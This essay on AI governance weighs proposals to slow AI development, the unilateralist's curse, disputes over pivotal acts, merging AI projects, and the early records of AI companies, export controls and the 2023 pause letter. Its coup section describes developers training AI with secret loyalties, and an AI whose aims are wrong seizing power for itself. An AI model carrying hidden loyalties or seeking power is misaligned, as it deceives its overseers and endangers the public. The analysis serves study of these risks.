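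A ban has some support outside Congress. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2025 that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The proposed ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Requiring public support would meet much of Haggstrom's demand for consent.

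Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though far fewer may want a ban. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law must first survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. Unless two-thirds of both houses override the President's veto, supporters of a ban may have to wait until 2029, after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect SAR.

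### Which proposals need a short forecast?

| Proposal | Who would act | What would trigger it | Reliance on short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | US government, then other countries | Nothing specified; work on the tools starts now | Low |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress and leading companies | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | Low |
| AI Futures Project's pause | All leading companies, then governments | The prospect of SAR in 2027 | High |
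| Altman and Brockman's limits | Leading companies | A model reaches an agreed level of ability | Low |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress and a new department | The bill becomes law | Low for the ban on superintelligence, high for the immediate pause |

The proposals that rely least on a forecast tie the slowdown to what AI can do. If no model gets close to the limit until 2040, Altman and Brockman's rule will delay nothing until then. The early work on the July letter's tools would also have little downside if strong AI turned out to be far away.

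The date still affects how quickly people need to prepare these measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If AI research may be automated in 2027, Congress has to pass a waiting period within months for it to be useful. Very short timelines also count against proposals that take years to carry out, including the more ambitious international agreements.

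An immediate pause is the hardest to justify if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the risk is 20%, strong AI is really 14 years away, and researchers would remove 5% of the remaining risk in each year of waiting. A one-year pause would then reduce the risk by about one percentage point. That is less than the 1.9 points required in Bostrom's model, but more than the half point required with the actual death rate and far more than the 0.08 points required if only humanity's survival matters. The practical dangers of an early pause may therefore be a stronger objection than the year of lost benefits. For example, if companies stopped in 2027 and nothing alarming followed, they might refuse to stop again in 2039.

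## What are the dangers of leaving it to a small group?

A small group can found an AI company, publish a dangerous method or turn its AI against its rivals without anyone else's agreement, whereas most proposals for slowing AI need many parties to agree. The group can act quickly, but nobody can stop it if it has misjudged the situation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this ability to act alone leads to bad decisions even when everyone involved cares only about the common good.

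### The most optimistic actor decides

Suppose five AI companies are each deciding whether to let anyone download their powerful model. Releasing any of the models would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for certain, so each company makes its own estimate. If four see the harm and the fifth does not, the fifth releases its model, and the others' caution doesn't prevent the harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, where the actor who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone because any of them can go ahead alone.

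If the true value of a release is −1 and each company's error is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, each company has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release worthwhile. The chance that at least one of the five companies goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With twenty companies, it is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. In general, if each of *N* actors has a chance *p* of wrongly favouring a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

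Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The companies underestimate the benefits as often as they overestimate them, but only the overestimates have any effect. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has often paid too much.

The opposite error appears when everyone has to agree. If a treaty would do good, with a true value of +1, each party has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, and one refusal is enough to block it. The table compares three ways of deciding:

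| Who decides | Five actors: harmful action goes ahead | Five actors: good action fails | Twenty actors: harmful action goes ahead | Twenty actors: good action fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 0.01% | 97% | Almost never |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% | Almost never | 97% |

An AI company can now join the race or speed it up on its own judgement, but an industry-wide pause needs the consent of every leading developer. Even if all of them were unselfish, this imbalance would lead to too much racing and too little slowing down. Commercial motives make both problems worse.

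These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. If they read the same few reports and know the same people, as AI forecasters tend to, the curse is milder but a vote also helps less. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance of a bad decision is 16% under any of the three rules.

### Can well-meaning actors correct for this?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act or veto alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias.

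One way to follow the principle is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and the people involved may not know of one another. Sometimes the evidence is also dangerous to share, as when a researcher wants to ask a hundred colleagues whether to publish the recipe for a weapon.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make them, assuming the value of possible actions averages zero and varies about as much as people's errors do. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

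*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through a similar case. Five scientists are each deciding whether to publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist's judgement is right 75% of the time. One of them judges it good. Her decision matters only if the other four will not publish, which suggests that all four thought it harmful. In that case the chance that the paper is good is 1/(1 + 3³), or less than 4%, so she should not publish.

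But if everyone reasons like this and always keeps quiet, she can't tell from their silence what they think, and she should trust her own judgement after all. Each scientist who likes the paper should instead publish it only some of the time, at a rate of about 15% if there are fifteen scientists. By the same formulas, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time. That is better than the 99% if they all simply followed their own opinions, but much worse than the 2% if they asked one another and took a majority vote.

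The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but let a group or an institution decide what to do. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. They waited until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of them accepted. Where no such process exists, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those able to act hold a vote or, if that is impossible, imagine how it would go.

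It is less clear who should vote. If three companies could build a dangerous system and two of them want to, a vote among the three approves it, even if millions of other people would object. Such a vote also leaves out people who could have built the system but decided years ago that nobody should. This is a serious flaw in the case of AI, because many of the people most worried about the technology have chosen not to work at the leading companies.

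### Have lone actors usually been right?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history gives little support to a rule of conformity. It cites people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Pressure to conform is already strong, so giving people another reason to defer could do more harm than good.

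Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In 1859, for instance, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, saying that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by making people bolder.

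Most of the admired dissenters told the truth, rescued people or refused to take part in something. Stanislav Petrov, another of the critics' examples, was a Soviet officer who declined to treat a missile alarm as real. These cases are a good argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. They give little support to a large, irreversible action such as building a new kind of AI, which is more like Austin's release of rabbits.

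### The dispute over pivotal acts

The most drastic way to act alone is a pivotal act, which would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) why he thinks nothing milder would work:

1. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
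2. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in chips and software stops worldwide.
3. A careful developer that builds only weak, safe AI therefore doesn't solve the problem, because somebody else will build the dangerous kind.
4. The developer has to use its AI to stop the others, and an AI that can do so is powerful enough to be dangerous itself. If a weak one were enough, people could probably do the job today without it.

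His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and does not recommend doing it. He thinks developers are not on course to make such a system safe. The argument is therefore mainly about how hard the problem is, but some readers took it as a plan.

By 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured a plan in which the first careful company to build AGI shuts down the others by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe version if every project continues. He disagrees that this makes force necessary. Well before the company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. They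 can then help to regulate the whole industry.

Critch also argues that a company which plans a pivotal act does damage long before it can carry one out. It must hire people willing to attack other companies' property, and other organisations will be reluctant to work with them. As the company grows, its employees will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. A chief executive might fear that a developer with such views would steal the AI and use it against the company. People also change jobs, so rivals will hear of the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the company does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

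In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes spreading the work over many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts, so no single group would control the whole system or change the world overnight. He thinks humanity should have some emergency means of destroying AI hardware, but that AI companies should not build it.

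Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the result would be a global dictatorship. Other readers doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. One pointed out that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous, although its risks are much easier to understand. About a year later, that reader partly conceded the point because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

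Events in 2026 partly support each side. METR's report and the July break-in at Hugging Face changed minds, as Critch expected, and members of Congress have introduced bills. But Congress has not yet required any company to slow down.

Another commenter asked what the careful company would do the day after it destroyed the world's chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and chip makers would start rebuilding. To stop them, the company would need to resist armies and watch every factory indefinitely, which amounts to governing the world. The main weakness of the pivotal act seems to be that it would need the same permanent monitoring that Yudkowsky finds alarming in Critch's alternative, but controlled by one company that nobody chose.

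Defenders of the idea still have a reasonable point. One of them argued that an action can cause less harm itself yet leave the world in more danger. In the early days of Covid, for example, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of tests did far more damage. If Critch's process has almost no chance of succeeding, the fact that it causes less harm itself is a weak reason to prefer it. Two commenters gave almost opposite estimates. One gave a planned pivotal act a 2–5% chance of being the solution, while another gave the same low odds to a process spread over many institutions.

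### One project or several?

A less extreme way to prevent a race is to merge the competitors. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say it is very unclear whether merging all Western AGI development would be good, but their best guess is that it would do net harm.

| | How a single project could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
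| Racing within the West | It would have no Western rivals | Companies would no longer compete to look safest or expose one another's faults |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could give it a longer lead, and so more time to pause | China might merge its own projects, and talk of beating China could make a pause politically harder |
| Theft of the AI | There would be fewer places to guard, with the government's help | Spies would attack sooner and try harder |
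| Concentration of power | It could be designed with strong checks | The checks would depend on policy, which those in charge could change |

Hadshar and Davidson consider the last row decisive. Competing companies have to sell their best AI to the public, which spreads its benefits and gives other people the means to resist abuse. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work closely with the US government, merging two centres of power that might have checked each other. The project's designers could let many companies adapt and sell its AI, but only for as long as the government allowed it.

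The unilateralist's curse favours merging AI projects, because fewer projects means fewer chances for somebody to be careless. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does so is then 23%. If a coup were possible only under a single project, merging the five would make the world safer as long as the chance of a coup stayed below about 18%. If regulation reduced each project's risk from 5% to 2%, that limit would fall to about 8%. Good regulation therefore weakens the case for a merger, as Hadshar and Davidson argue.

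A project shared among several countries might reduce the danger of a national coup. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the pros and cons of such a project and tentatively argues that it is feasible and desirable. However, the partners would have to agree on who controls the AI before any of them had it.

### How a few people could seize power

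A coup has always needed many helpers. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, Davidson and two colleagues argue that AI could remove this safeguard if it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and think that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three main dangers:

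- **Loyalty to one leader.** If AI replaces soldiers and officials, whoever is in charge could make the whole workforce obey them personally.
- **Secret loyalties.** A few developers could train an AI to serve them while it appears to serve everybody. If the army then adopted it, the developers would have hidden control of the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup.

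In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes three ways to seize power. Plotters could take over the existing armed forces, build their own force of AI-controlled weapons, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A private group building its own army would need factories and time, and a government might notice. An elected leader already has an army and the appearance of legality, so the election route seems the most plausible in a democracy.

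Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects forbid such uses, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single developer could control them all. These measures would be harder to apply to a single merged project, because there would be no independent rival skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty.

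A coup attempt can also increase the risk of AI takeover. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with the means of seizing power, and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI's aims were wrong, it could take that power for itself. This possibility matters to the case for letting one group dominate in order to prevent AI takeover, because even a well-meaning group would depend on its AI in the same way.

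### Does a dominant project protect everyone else?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the assumption that ordinary people could not defend themselves against superintelligent AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). People who favour a single leader often make this assumption and conclude that the only hope is for the right group to build such an AI first. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers by 2030 and kills almost everyone with biological weapons, while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, doctors cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a world that could do this could also protect itself much better against disease.

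He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make an 18-fold reduction. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one on average, and die out. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers could use AI to find flaws before they release their software, and people could have their own AI to warn them of manipulation.

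These defences could be imperfect and still give a powerful AI a reason not to attack, because the attack might at least partly fail. But many different groups would have to control the defences. If the dominant project also ran the police, the computer networks and the news, and its AI turned out to have the wrong aims, nobody could resist it. Buterin sees a dominant project as dangerous because it removes everyone else's defences. He favours spreading AI widely enough that no one gets far ahead, and also supports slowing the most advanced systems.

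The strongest reply is that wide access also arms attackers. Suppose a million people can use an AI that could help them start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 63%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, except that here the harm comes from malice rather than honest error. Buterin himself excludes some threats from his argument about disease, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks people could defend themselves against these too.

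How widely AI should be shared depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, which varies by field. A company can update its software in days, but replacing the air filters in a country's buildings takes years. It therefore makes sense to give defenders early access to AI that finds software flaws, and to keep AI that can design a pandemic pathogen away from the public. Making everything open, or giving everything to one project, ignores these differences.

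### What happens when time is short?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, and he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom et al. leave open whether he made the wrong decision, but his story shows how a frightening forecast about a rival can persuade a cautious person to act alone.

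Haste makes the unilateralist's curse worse by giving people less time to check their judgement. Suppose that haste doubles the typical error in the example of the five companies. Each company's chance of wrongly favouring the release rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. Fewer companies may be able to build strong AI if it arrives soon, but even with only three hasty companies the chance would be 67%, still higher than the 58% for five companies that took their time.

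The remedies also take time. The microbiologists waited more than half a year for their conference at Asilomar. If AI research may be automated during 2027, companies that want to consult one another need to agree how to do so before they face a decision.

A short deadline weakens both sides' arguments in the dispute over pivotal acts. Governments would have less time to set up the shared process that Critch wants. But the careful company would also have less time to find out whether its AI was safe, and a rushed attack with an unreliable AI could cause the catastrophe. The company would be most tempted to act when it had only a few months' lead, which is when it would know least about its AI.

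Concentration of power becomes more dangerous too. Wiblin lists automated AI research and the speed of AI progress among the risk factors for a coup. If progress is very fast, a lead of a few months may give one group a decisive strategic advantage before auditors have learned how to find secret loyalties. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice without anyone planning it. Mia Taylor estimated for Forethought that a dominant United States would be about three times as likely to suffer a coup in her 2027 case as in her 2045 one.

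Buterin acknowledges that his argument is weaker the sooner dangerous AI arrives. Openly available models are months behind the best private ones, and improving the air in most buildings would take far longer. If dangerous AI comes soon, wide access may help attackers before the defences exist, while exclusive access makes a coup easier. A sensible middle course is to spread oversight faster than the AI itself. A developer can let independent evaluators, several branches of government and a few trusted defenders examine its best system within weeks, without letting everyone download it.

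## What have early interventions by small groups achieved?

Small groups have been acting on the belief that powerful AI might come soon for more than a decade, so their results can now be compared with their expectations. Four well-known cases are the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, the growth of AI safety as a field, US controls on chip exports, and the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

Four famous cases can't show how often small groups succeed, because they leave out projects that failed quietly or that people dropped because they seemed too dangerous. The cases also overlap, since several involve some of the same people and donors. Strong AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether any of these efforts has made its arrival safer. The cases are more useful for checking which of the actors' expectations came true.

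### Two careful companies

OpenAI (2015) began as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and donors committed $1 billion. Its founders thought that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They encouraged researchers to publish and wanted AI to be spread as widely "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

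Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 with a narrower argument. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so somebody careful has to build large models. The founders admitted that this could speed up a dangerous technology, so they generally didn't publish research that made AI more capable. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, they used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This may have delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year, until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in 2023.

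In notes on the founding essay, Andy Matuschak objected that it did not discuss incentives. He argued that founders, investors and employees would all face strong pressure to go faster, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would resist.

| What the founders hoped | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would not have to make money for investors | It was preparing to sell shares, reportedly at a valuation above $1 trillion |
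| OpenAI's leadership would put the public good first | The non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave |
| Anthropic would do safety research on frontier models | It did, and published much of it |
| Rivals would copy Anthropic's safety policy | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones |
| Anthropic would stop training if its safeguards fell behind | It dropped this promise in February 2026 |

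The last two rows concern Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it reported that the old version had led it to build classifiers, programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it was using them by May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now also call for leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

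Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its researchers often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

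An executive defended dropping Anthropic's promise to pause by saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But the promise was supposed to hold even under competitive pressure. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

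### Did they speed up the race?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who feared AI did more than anyone else to accelerate it:

- **DeepMind.** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, met one of its founders at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, was another important early investor.
- **OpenAI.** Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave it $30 million and received a board seat.
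- **Anthropic.** It soon received $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX.

Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether warning people about powerful AI might inspire them to build it. Both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits of warning people would outweigh that risk.

The connections are real, but Landau-Taylor does not estimate how much longer AI's advances would have taken without these people. Anthropic's own essay contains some of the strongest evidence for the charge. In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Partly because of these results, they led the training of GPT-3.

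Others were close behind, however. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar patterns in 2017, and Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that same year. Google had also built a capable chatbot by 2021 but had not opened it to the public. OpenAI therefore probably sped up the commercial race more than it sped up the underlying science. It may have brought AI forward by months or years, and there is no good way to tell which.

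A defender of these companies would have to show that their research and example reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than they increase it by hastening strong AI. As a rough calculation, suppose that strong AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A company that brings the date forward by six months then adds about one percentage point to the risk, and one that brings it forward by two years adds 3.8 points. Nobody has measured how much these companies have increased or reduced the risk.

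### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work inadequate, not fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

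Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic partly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These statements weaken the hope that a careful company would solve the problem in time, but Anthropic may still have made the problem smaller.

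Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left OpenAI in October and urged AI companies to adopt safeguards like those at nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

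*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), by another former Anthropic employee, gives the most balanced account. It credits the company with valuable safety research, useful precedents and real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run. Anthropic delayed that run months after dropping its promise to pause, which shows that it could slow down without that promise. But Zarkesh finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world.

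According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. People who believe their company is the most responsible can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because there is less need to race rivals who are also responsible. Zarkesh thinks this distrust has made cooperation harder.

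People who resign are not a random sample of employees, and those who stay have careers and often shares to protect, so neither group is neutral. But Zarkesh's steps match the public record, and Matuschak had pointed to the same weakness in the founding essay.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded employees should leave. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives researchers somewhere else to go, but it has yet to show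 that its approach can match frontier models.

Coxon probably had more influence in the week he resigned from Anthropic than in most weeks he worked there. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after his post, and that the heads of several companies then called for a slowdown. But people listened because he had worked there, and an employee can resign in protest only once. If every careful researcher left, a company would also have fewer people able to notice problems.

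### The field of AI safety

Ord argued in 2014 that building up the field early would multiply the work people could do later. The growth did happen. In his Forethought essay he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". That field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates the number of full-time workers, or their equivalent, as follows:

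| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 300 | 600 |
| Governance and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

That would be growth of 40% a year, but McAleese's newer method also gives higher figures for earlier years, so the true rate was probably lower. Funding has grown faster, with Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to this work rising about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

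The small field of AI safety has produced methods that are now widely used. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Most leading chatbots came to depend on it. Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities and publish safety frameworks, both of which were rare before 2023.

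Governments also took up some of the field's ideas. Bengio said in a 2025 post that he had co-written the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI companies. A few authors helped to set expectations for every large developer that sells AI in Europe, as the argument for acting early predicts. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, which would have protected whistleblowers and made companies publish safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after nearly the whole US technology industry opposed it, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. A year later the state passed a milder transparency law.

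Adoption of a technique doesn't prove that it improved safety. Human feedback made models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, which helped start the commercial race. Anthropic still counts it as safety research because later methods built on it. Companies would probably have developed something similar anyway, since they needed models that followed instructions. They had less commercial reason to invent tests of whether models could help make biological weapons, or policies that restrict their own training, so the safety field's influence is easiest to see in those measures. Governments might have demanded them eventually, however.

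### Chip export controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, including advanced chips. The following month, US officials restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The officials did not need a new vote in Congress, so this was concentrated action by a few people using government power.

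The controls had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections to keep it within the limits, and the United States did not ban it until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, but allowed them again that summer. Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

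Some evidence suggests that even these leaky controls slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to foreign data centres. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in the rule, but it suggests that these data centres had been making up for much of what the earlier controls took away.

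Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind American ones. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic helped them catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If so, two early interventions have worked against each other, because officials restricted China's access to chips while a careful American company produced answers that Chinese developers could learn from.

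Some evidence suggests that the controls also encouraged Chinese chipmaking. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. In 2024 the Chinese government set up its third chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. But China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up the first fund in 2014, and analysts had found a Chinese chip of the same generation as Huawei's in July 2022, three months before the controls. The controls probably made that goal more urgent and guaranteed customers for Chinese chips, but nobody knows how much of the progress they caused.

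Ord points out that whether this matters depends on the date. By 2035 China will have had 13 years to respond, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the rules but focused on shorter timelines.

Suppose the controls immediately halve China's supply of AI chips, but then make that supply grow 5% or 10% a year faster than it otherwise would have. The table shows the supply as a share of what China would have had without controls.

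| Year | Growth 5% a year faster | Growth 10% a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 50% |
| 2027 | 64% | 81% |
| 2030 | 74% | 107% |
| 2035 | 94% | 173% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how the same policy can look wise if strong AI arrives in 2027 and foolish if it arrives in 2035. The benefit is gone by early 2030 in the right-hand column but lasts until about the end of 2036 in the middle one. An official would therefore need to know how strongly China's chip industry responds to controls as well as when strong AI will arrive.

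### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 experts, including Bengio, signed it (Fortune, 2023). They wanted all developers to pause and use the time to agree on safety rules, and they wanted governments to intervene if the companies refused.

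No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Bengio told the Financial Times that a race is hard to stop once it has started, and that this one was becoming "a vicious circle". Musk, a signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Even full compliance might have changed less than the signatories hoped. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, while Google was training its Gemini models to catch up with GPT-4, so the pause could have protected OpenAI's lead. There were also few safety researchers to use the extra time. By McAleese's estimates, a field of 400 people could have done 200 person-years of safety work in six months, compared with 550 for the field of 2025. This supports Bostrom's view that a pause does more good if it comes later.

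Landau-Taylor rejects the idea of buying time because he thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. This is a fair objection to assuming that politicians will use a delay well. But since 2023 there have been many more safety researchers, better tests of dangerous abilities and the first state AI laws, and none of this required a more competent federal government. AI has also become far more powerful, so it is unclear whether people are better prepared for it overall.

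The letter may have influenced public debate more than the pace of development. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, and nobody can separate the letter's effect from theirs.

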